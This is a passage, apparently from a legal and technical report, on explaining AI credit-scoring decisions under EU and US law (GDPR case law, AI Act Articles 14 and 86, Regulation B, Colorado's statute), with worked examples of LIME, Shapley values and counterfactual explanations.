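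Both readings assume that an explanation from the supplier would help the officer. Researchers have tested this many times, and the results are mixed at best.

The experiment closest to Article 14's purpose was in medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, sometimes with advice from an AI model. Some models were deliberately biased, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced the model, which should have helped them notice when it was relying on something irrelevant.

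| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI, and the biased advice lowered it by 11 points. Explanations restored only about 2 of those points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even a gain of about 7 points, the top of the confidence interval, would have left much of the loss.

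Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it is right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school entrance test with an AI's help.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern among 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. Some physicians saw the part of the image that led to the AI's advice, while others saw similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, accuracy was 92.8% for physicians who saw the highlighted area and 85.3% for the others. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1% respectively. The difference on wrong advice is small and could be noise, but highlighting didn't help physicians catch the AI's errors, even though it helped them benefit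 from its correct answers. With an AI that is usually right, this kind of explanation can raise average accuracy simply because people follow the advice more often. That gain is worth having, but the aim of Article 14 is for people to notice when the system is wrong.

Replacing the opaque model with a readable one may not solve the problem either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants could see the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a model with just two inputs and visible weights were better at predicting what it would do. However, participants who could see the weights were worse at correcting the model's large errors, such as an inflated price for a one-bedroom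 apartment with three bathrooms, probably because the additional numbers distracted them from how odd the apartment was. These results weaken the case for AESIA's preference for readable models, at least as a way of improving oversight by non-experts. They may not apply to a specialist who has plenty of time to audit the model.

Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues gave factory workers and radiologists heat maps showing where an AI had found a possible defect or lung lesion. The factory workers, who made 9,600 assessments, performed 7.7 percentage points better with the heat maps than with AI advice alone. The radiologists, who made 5,650, performed 4.7 points better. A worker shown the suspicious spot on a circuit board can check it for a defect.

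*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. An explanation that made the AI's answer easier to check reduced reliance on wrong answers in hard mazes. It made little difference in easy mazes, because people could check the answer almost as quickly without it.

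Nobody can check a credit score in this way, because the default it predicts hasn't happened yet, but the officer can check the facts in the file. If the screen lists a missed payment among the five factors, the officer can look it up and may find that the bank recorded it by mistake. The officer is less likely to notice from the same list that the model gives postcode too much weight, because the officer doesn't know the right weight. An explanation would probably help an officer spot bad inputs more than it would help them spot a bad model, but the experiments above didn't test this on loan officers.

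The wider literature is also discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to this result. The experiments varied widely, so a good explanation could still help with a particular task, but a provider can't assume that its own explanations will help.

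Human oversight can be a weak safeguard against discrimination by AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A bank might therefore satisfy a checklist by putting a trained person in charge of each lending decision, and discriminatory recommendations would still get through.

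### Testing the officer and the explanation together

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the choice between checklists and experiments with real users. Checklists take little effort but may miss ineffective oversight, while experiments take more effort and depend on the setting. For a screen that thousands of loan officers will use, an experiment seems worth the effort.

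The supplier could recruit 200 officers from several banks and give each an application with a score it knows is wrong. Half would see the five factors and half would see only the score. Suppose 75 of the 100 officers who see the factors accept the wrong score, compared with 60 of the 100 who don't. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 45 tries, so the supplier should conclude that its explanation makes oversight worse.

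The supplier should also test officers on correct scores. If an explanation made officers distrust every score, they would catch more wrong ones but also overturn more correct ones. The wrong scores should include some caused by errors in an applicant's file and some caused by faults in the model, because an explanation may help officers catch one kind and not the other.

If the factors prove harmful, the supplier can change how officers use them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this approach with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Those who had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, or had to wait for its advice, followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw the advice with an explanation. Participants also tended to like the more effective designs least. So if a bank chooses its scoring software by asking officers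 which screen they prefer, it may pick the one that protects applicants least.

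## The explanation owed to a person affected by a decision

An explanation that helps the loan officer may be useless to the applicant. She wants to know why the bank refused her, so she can correct a mistake, argue her case or improve her chances next time. For several years lawyers disagreed about whether EU law gave her any right to find out.

### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Companies can still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) separately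 lets her request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Neither article mentions an explanation of the decision. That phrase appears only in recital 71, which isn't binding.

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR contains no right to have a particular decision explained. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted to put a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it in the recital. They also noted that Article 15 uses the same words about "logic" as Articles 13 and 14, which cover what a company must tell people when it obtains their data. At that point there is usually no decision to explain, so they argued that the words can only refer to how the system works in general. On this reading, the applicant could learn that the bank's model considers income, debts and payment history, but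 not which of them led to her refusal.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision. They also doubted that anyone can fully explain a system without explaining its decisions. Most models always give the same output for the same input, so someone who understands the whole model and has the applicant's data can work out why she got her score.

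That last argument works for a short scorecard but not for a large model, because nobody fully understands one. The argument from purpose is stronger. An applicant who doesn't know why the bank refused her can't do much with a right to contest the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided the matter largely on that ground, after settling what counts as an automated decision.

### When a score is already a decision

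A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the result. The Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument that it made no decision itself, OQ might not have been able to get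 an explanation from anyone, because a lender generally can't explain a score that somebody else calculated.

The bank in the running example is in a different position, because it runs the scoring software itself and its own officer makes the final decision. The judgment doesn't directly cover that arrangement, but its reasoning suggests looking at how often officers depart from the score. If the model recommended refusing 1,000 applicants and the officers refused 990 of them, the bank would struggle to deny that the score was decisive. If the officers studied each file and refused 700, those refusals were probably human decisions. The CJEU didn't set a threshold between those figures.

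The better the bank's officers are at exercising independent judgement, as Article 14 of the AI Act intends, the weaker the applicant's claim to an explanation under the GDPR. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR applies "at least" to the automated decisions that Article 22 covers, so it might cover others too, but the Court has ruled only on those decisions.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the leading case on what an explanation must contain, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she was not creditworthy enough according to an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

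An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency hadn't explained enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, rejected CK's application because it found that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had told her nothing new. CK went to court again, and the court appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also included scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

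In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR contains a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result. The Court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It used recital 71 to interpret the binding article and didn't discuss the drafting history that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had relied on. They were still right that the GDPR limits its protection by focusing on solely automated decisions.

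A company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't concise or intelligible enough. The company also can't refuse to explain on the grounds that the system is too complicated. The CJEU added that the Vienna court could find it enough for the agency to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

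Suppose the bank's model is the logistic regression with three hundred weights. The applicant's estimated risk of default is 14%, the bank's limit is 10%, and her file records a missed payment, which has a weight of 0.7. If the bank sent her all the weights, the answer would be exact but would fail the Court's test. A letter stating that the bank "combined your data using recognised statistical methods" would fail too. A better letter would tell her what her risk would have been without the missed payment:

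- Her odds of default are 0.14/0.86, or about 0.163.
- Removing the missed payment divides the odds by e^0.7, or about two, which leaves 0.081.
- Odds of 0.081 correspond to a risk of about 7.5%, so the bank would have accepted her.

She can use this, because she knows whether she missed a payment.

It is less clear that this sentence alone describes the procedure "actually applied", because many models could produce it, including one that also penalised her postcode heavily. The Court wrote only that a national court "could" find such information "sufficiently transparent and intelligible", which concerns clarity more than completeness. The remark is probably best read as guidance for credit-scoring cases like CK's. A careful bank would also name the other factors that mattered most.

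The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation was accurate. It feared that any company could otherwise give false reasons without being caught. The CJEU did not require that much. It noted that CK has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct, and that the agency must explain why her actual result differed from the good score it had sent her. The applicant is therefore entitled to a faithful explanation but has no general right to the means of testing it. In practice, she may have to rely on an authority or a court to do so.

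### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal a company's or third party's trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules this out, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state can't decide the result in advance. A company that believes a full explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must instead give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person receives. It can withhold some of the information, but under recital 63 of the GDPR the result should not be a refusal to provide anything.

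The applicant's right to an explanation conflicts less with the lender's trade secrets than it seems to. A lender's most valuable secrets are its formula, weights and code, and the Court regards a bare formula as a poor explanation. The bank can tell the applicant that a missed payment pushed her over the limit without revealing the other 299 weights.

Some leakage is hard to avoid, though. Anyone who reads that the applicant's risk would have fallen from 14% to 7.5% can work backwards through the calculation above to recover the weight of 0.7. A competitor who collected enough such letters could reconstruct a good part of a simple model. An authority could reasonably let the bank leave out the percentages and state only that it would have accepted her. The applicant would lose little by this.

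The secrets may also belong to the bank's supplier. Even if the bank had agreed by contract never to explain the scores, it would still owe the applicant an explanation, so it should secure the information it needs before it buys the system.

### What Article 86 requires

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in the European Commission's *Article 86*. It consists of these elements:

| Element | What the article provides | The refused loan |
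|---|---|---|
| Decision | The deployer decides on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III | Covered even if the officer exercised real judgement |
| Excluded systems | Those for critical infrastructure, in point 2 of the annex | Not relevant |
| Effect | Legal or similarly significant effects, which the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | Probably met; her own view of the harm counts |
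| Who must explain | The deployer | The bank, not its supplier |
| AI's role | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's part in the procedure | For example, that the model recommended refusal and the officer could override it |
| Main elements | A clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of the decision | The score, the limit and probably the main factors behind the score |
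| Exceptions | Restrictions in EU law, or in national law that complies with it | Depends on the country |
| Other rights | Applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right | See below |

The phrase "main elements of the decision taken" leaves the most room for argument. The bank could reply that the model estimated a risk of 14%, that the limit is 10%, and that the officer saw no reason to make an exception. This answer covers the AI's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but it does not explain why the model arrived at 14%. The wording allows this narrow reading because it refers to the elements of the decision, not of the score.

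The fuller reading is more persuasive because the explanation must be "meaningful", and recital 171 adds that it should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The CJEU required reasons in CK's case for much the same purpose. Where the score settled the outcome, a court would probably want to know what drove the score. But this inference rests on a different law, and a bank's lawyers could fairly dispute it.

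Article 86 applies only where EU law does not otherwise provide a right to an explanation, so it adds little when a decision is fully automated and the GDPR already requires one. It adds more when a human really decides, but it may still add little for consumer loans. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, entitles consumers to a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, whether or not a human takes part. Article 86 could matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after reading an AI-generated ranking.

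### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 has formally started to apply before the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but the right to an explanation is arguably usable today. The article identifies systems by reference to Annex III, which lists credit scoring and isn't in the postponed sections. The legislators could have postponed Article 86 by name and didn't. A bank can also explain its own decision without the technical standards that the European Union was waiting for.

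The case against the right applying yet is stronger. Article 86 covers a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and a system becomes high-risk only through Article 6, which is among the postponed rules. Being listed isn't enough, because Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk. It would be odd for the right to apply before the category it depends on has legal effect. The bank may also need information from its supplier to explain the score, and the supplier's duty under Article 13 to provide instructions is postponed too.

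Some applicants may never benefit from Article 86 of the AI Act. The Act's exemption for older high-risk systems applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers. A bank that keeps using an exempt scoring model can therefore argue that it never owes an explanation under Article 86. An applicant refused credit today would do better to rely on the GDPR and consumer credit law, and to cite Article 86 only as an additional ground.

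### American refusal notices

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, they must send an *adverse-action notice* that either states the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. A statement that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score is not specific enough. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

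This duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so lenders and applicants don't need to argue about how much the officer relied on the score. But the American notice gives the applicant less information than the explanation CK won. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying how or why this counted against the applicant, or what would have changed the result.

Nor does Regulation B prescribe one way of choosing the principal reasons. The commentary accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed, and it also accepts a comparison with all applicants. These can lead to different answers. Suppose a lender uses a scorecard on which more points mean lower risk, and it reports the two factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average:

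| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 24 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 28 | 42 |
| Income | 30 | 34 | 48 |

Compared with people who just passed, she lost most on credit history (15 points) and debts (8). Compared with all applicants, she lost most on debts (22) and income (18). A notice based on either comparison would be accurate and lawful, but from the first she might conclude that she should wait for a longer credit history, and from the second that she needs to earn more. The "principal" reasons therefore depend partly on the choice of comparison, even for a model that anyone can read.

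### The withdrawn federal guidance

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, once explained how these rules apply to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender may not base credit decisions on a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. Circular 2023-03 added that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on the government's sample form if it isn't the real one.

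According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final". In the meantime, the bureau has decided not to enforce or rely on the circulars.

The duty to give specific and accurate reasons still applies, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. Neither contains an exception for complicated models, so the circulars' main conclusion was a fairly direct reading of existing law. The National Consumer Law Center explains that consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation (NCLC, 2025). Lenders probably now face a lower risk that the federal regulator will ask how they know their reasons are right.

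### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A legal challenge by xAI could have delayed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date and noted that California's rules on automated decisions start the same day.

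The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions in areas such as lending, hiring, housing and insurance. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. A human officer's involvement therefore doesn't exempt a decision from the law, although it may exempt one from Article 22 of the GDPR.

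Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. The deployer must also explain how the person can find out which system and kinds of data it used, correct wrong data, and request human review. The act does not expressly require the deployer to give reasons for the decision. The closest provision is the definition of human review, which requires the reviewer to be able to understand the principal factors behind the output. The person may therefore have a right to review by someone who can understand those factors, but no right to be told what they are.

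The state's draft rules of August 2026 went much further. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the notice to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a risk score was one of them, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. A deployer that couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons would be breaking the law. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains that employers therefore couldn't use a tool for decisions in Colorado if its vendor can't produce the reasons behind an individual output.

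This resembles the withdrawn federal circular, but it would apply well beyond credit. It may also be open to legal challenge. The legislature told the attorney general to "clarify" the required disclosures, and a company could argue that a duty to give reasons adds a new requirement. The attorney general could answer that the legislature wanted people to receive "meaningful" information about decisions, and that a description of the system's role means little without reasons.

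The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions still went beyond the act. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. The state must adopt final rules by 1 January, and they may not keep all of the August wording.

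A bank in Colorado can use its federal notice to satisfy both laws if it adds the information Colorado requires, including how to find out about the system and how to request a review.

### The properties of a lawful explanation

Despite their different wording, these laws require much the same things of an explanation:

| Property | GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | Article 86 | US credit notices | Colorado's August draft |
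|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Procedure "actually applied" | Implied by "meaningful" | Factors actually considered or scored | Accurate reasons |
| Individual | Her data and her result | The decision taken | Reasons for her refusal | Reasons for her outcome |
| Selective | Concise | Main elements | Principal reasons, usually up to four | Principal reasons |
| Understandable | Plain language | Clear | Specific reasons | Plain language |
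| Useful | Lets her contest the decision | Lets her exercise her rights, under the recital | Only indirectly | Lets her correct data or seek review |

None of them expressly requires *stability*, which means that an explanation stays the same when the bank reruns its method or makes a trivial change to an input. But explanations must be somewhat stable to be accurate. If the bank's software attributes the decision to the applicant's debts on Monday and to her postcode on Tuesday, using the same model, data and basis for comparison, at least one of the explanations is misleading.

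A short list of true reasons can also leave out most of what led to a decision. If a missed payment and high debts account for nearly all of the applicant's excess risk, a bank can explain the refusal accurately by naming both. But if three hundred inputs each raised her risk slightly, a bank that names the four largest might cover only a fifth of the total, and she could fix all four and still be refused. None of these laws specifies how much of a decision the stated reasons have to cover.

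A lender in that position can't use its model's complexity as an excuse. The CJEU rejected that excuse, Regulation B contains no exception for it, and Colorado's August draft would treat an inability to explain as a violation in itself. The legal pressure against opaque models is stronger here than under Article 13 of the AI Act, because a bank that can't find the true reasons for a refusal can't give a lawful explanation for it. None of these laws requires a model that people can read directly, so the bank may use a separate method to find the reasons, as long as it finds the right ones.

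## Whether feature scores and counterfactuals can explain a decision

A bank that can't interpret its own model needs a separate method to find the reasons for a refusal. The best known are LIME and Shapley values, which give each input a score, and counterfactual search, which looks for a change that would have altered the result. All three run the model on altered inputs, so they work on both boosted trees and neural networks. They can produce true statements about a refusal but are less good at identifying its main reason, because the answer often depends on settings that somebody has to choose and that the law doesn't specify.

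Suppose, for simplicity, that the bank's model uses only income and debt to calculate each applicant's credit score, where a higher score means lower risk. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 60. The refused applicant earns €30,000 a year, owes €20,000 and scores 50.

### LIME

LIME explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour around a single case. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe the procedure, which for the bank would go as follows:

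1. The software makes up several thousand applicants by randomly altering the refused applicant's details.
2. It runs the bank's model on each of them.
3. It gives each made-up applicant a weight, which is smaller the less they resemble her.
4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results, keeping only a few inputs. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation.

In step 4, the software looks for the linear formula g that minimises

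Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the real model's score for the made-up applicant z, and π(z) is that applicant's weight, exp(−D²/σ²). D is the distance between z and the refused applicant, and the user chooses σ. If σ is small, only made-up applicants close to the refused one count.

LIME's result can depend on the choice of σ. Suppose that, with debts like hers, the score stays at 50 for any income below €36,000 and then jumps to 62, as can happen with boosted trees. If σ is so small that only incomes within €4,000 of hers count, LIME will show that income makes no difference. With a larger σ, it will show that income matters a great deal. Both results correctly describe the model over the range of incomes they cover.

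Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The software can at least measure how well the formula fits, and a careful bank would reject explanations that fit badly. Results can also vary because the software generates the made-up applicants at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users shouldn't overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

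### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses them to divide a model's output among its inputs, and calls the result SHAP. The method needs a starting point, which can be an average over many people or a single reference applicant.

Reference applicant A earns €40,000, owes €5,000 and scores 70. To explain the 20-point gap between A and the refused applicant, the software puts the refused applicant's details into A's application and records each resulting score. The last column shows the results using another reference applicant, B, who earns €60,000, owes €10,000 and scores 75.

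| Income | Debt | Score with A as reference | Score with B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference's | Reference's | 70 | 75 |
| Hers | Reference's | 64 | 60 |
| Reference's | Hers | 62 | 70 |
| Hers | Hers | 50 | 50 |

For A, if the software changes income first, the score falls from 70 to 64, a loss of 6. If it changes income after debt, the score falls from 62 to 50, a loss of 12. The Shapley value of income is the average of the two, −9. Changing debt lowers the score by 8 points when it comes first and by 14 when it comes second, so the value of debt is −11. The two values add up to −20, the whole gap. The bank would name debt as the main reason.

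With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have her values and the rest have the reference's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before i does. With two inputs, it is always one half.

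Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only scores of their kind with three attractive properties: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to scores that lack these properties, but it doesn't determine which starting point to use.

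The calculation also quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. Three hundred inputs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so software estimates the values by sampling, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut, as a decision tree's does. Another option is to group the inputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses six groups, which need only 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant. But a bad result for the credit-card group, for example, doesn't show whether the applicant's balance was too high or her limit too low.

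### How the main reason changes

With B as the reference, income lowers the score by 15 points when it changes first and 20 when it changes second, so its value is −17.5. Debt lowers the score by 5 or 10 points, so its value is −7.5. Income is now the main reason by a wide margin, although neither the model nor the refused applicant has changed.

Both answers are accurate. She earns €10,000 less than A but €30,000 less than B, so her income explains more of the gap with B. If the bank averaged over both references, it would get a third accurate answer, with scores of −13.25 for income and −9.25 for debt. Those scores would change again if the bank added more people to the average.

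The table also shows something the Shapley values obscure, that correcting either income or debt alone would have reversed the refusal, whichever reference the bank uses. With A's income and her own debt, she would have scored 62, and with A's debt and her own income, 64. With B's income, she would have scored 70, and with B's debt, exactly 60.

An applicant who read the Shapley values as advice would miss this. A's income would raise her score by 12 points, because a low income lowers the score more when debts are high, as hers are. But using A, she might add back only the 9 points she lost for income, get 59, and conclude that a better income wouldn't be enough. The value of −9 is an average that includes how much a low income would lower the score of somebody with A's small debts.

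### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation avoids this mistake by describing a change and its actual result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Everything else stays constant, and ideally the change is as small as possible.

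To find one, a computer looks for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the altered applicant's score f(x′) is far from the target y′, which is 60 here. The second term is the distance between the real applicant and the altered one. The computer raises λ, the weight given to reaching the target, until the score is close enough.

The distance d needs a definition, because there is no natural way to compare a change in income with a change in, say, years at the same address. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. Suppose the refused applicant would reach 60 by earning €36,000 or by owing €10,000. In euros, the income change is smaller, at €6,000 against €10,000. But if income typically varies by €8,000 and debt by €20,000, the distances are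 0.75 and 0.5, so the debt change is closer.

A poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues tried several measures on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a plain squared distance, the search found that a student with a grade average of 3.7 would have been predicted to get average first-year grades if that 3.7 had been −1.6. When they adjusted the distance for how much each input varies, the search kept the student's earlier grades the same and lowered the exam score from 48 to about 32.

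The same experiment shows that a counterfactual can leave out a feature the model uses. The explanations for Black students involved changing their race to white, which revealed that the model used race. The explanations of the same model's decisions about white students never mentioned race. So if the bank tells the applicant that lower debts would have been enough, she can't conclude that the model ignored her postcode.

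The search also does not account for how one change causes another, which Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out because accurate causal models are hard to build. An applicant who changes jobs to earn €36,000 might find that her short time in the new job counts against her. A counterfactual is reliable about the data the bank had on file, which makes it useful for finding errors, but it is a weaker guide to the future.

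### Rating the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to measure which methods best suit the Act. They rated ten of them from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three categories:

- **Faithfulness:** whether the explanation leaves out irrelevant factors, includes the relevant ones, and covers the model's full rationale.
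- **Robustness:** whether it stays stable under trivial changes and resists manipulation.
- **Complexity:** whether it is short, and whether it is detailed.

They then decided how strongly each article requires each property. A mandatory property has a weight λ of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partial one 0.5. A method's result in a category is

Σ λ × (rating / 5) / Σ λ

and its overall score is the average over the categories that the article requires. They exclude methods of the wrong kind, for instance one that can explain only single decisions when Article 11 requires a description of the whole model.

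SHAP's score for Article 86 shows how this works. SHAP has the top rating of 5 on both of the faithfulness properties that they think Article 86 requires, which gives 1. It has 4 for stability and 4 for resistance to manipulation, which gives 0.8. It has 3 for being short, which gives 0.6. The average is 0.80. SHAP leads on every provision:

| Provision | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
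| Article 11 and Annex IV (documentation) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |
| Articles 13–14 (deployers and oversight) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 86 (affected persons) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |

RuleSHAP uses Shapley values to build a set of rules, Anchors finds a short if-then rule for a single case, and partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with one input. LIME is not among the leaders and has the lowest possible stability rating, 1, as does DiCE, the counterfactual search program in the comparison. Both can give different answers each time they run.

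These numbers are less precise than they look, because the ratings are expert judgements based on published research, not measurements. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues then revised every one. The researchers state that the scores are not proof of compliance. They also found that changing the legal weights by 0.2 did not change the rankings, but this check doesn't test the 1-to-5 ratings on which the results depend.

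Averaging the ratings is another weakness, because a high rating on one property can offset a low one on another. Anchors ranks second for Article 86 even though its stability rating is also 1 and Sovrano and colleagues treat stability as mandatory for that article. A court wouldn't let a bank make up for unreliable reasons by keeping them short. The list of properties also omits the choice of reference applicant, so SHAP can get the top rating for faithfulness and still give either debt or income as the main reason, depending on which reference applicant its user chooses.

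### Different methods and different runs

Practitioners often find that two explanation methods give different reasons for the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, and 21 had run into this. One described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in the other.

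Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several kinds of model and data. The methods disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants than on criminal records, possibly because the loan data had 20 inputs and the criminal records only seven. They also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

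The explanations can disagree without any of them being false, because they can measure different things. LIME with a small σ measures the effect of small changes, while Shapley values are based on a comparison with other people. But an applicant whose letter gives debt as the main reason can't tell which of these the bank used.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models on which the methods agree. This would make the bank's letters more consistent, but it wouldn't show that they are right, since two methods can give the same wrong answer.

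Even a single method can give different explanations of the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that SHAP explanations of a confident loan refusal varied substantially when researchers reran the procedure. SHAP software often compares the applicant with a random sample of about 100 other people, so each new sample changes the baseline. This casts doubt on the stability rating of 4 that Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP, at least when the software estimates the values by sampling.

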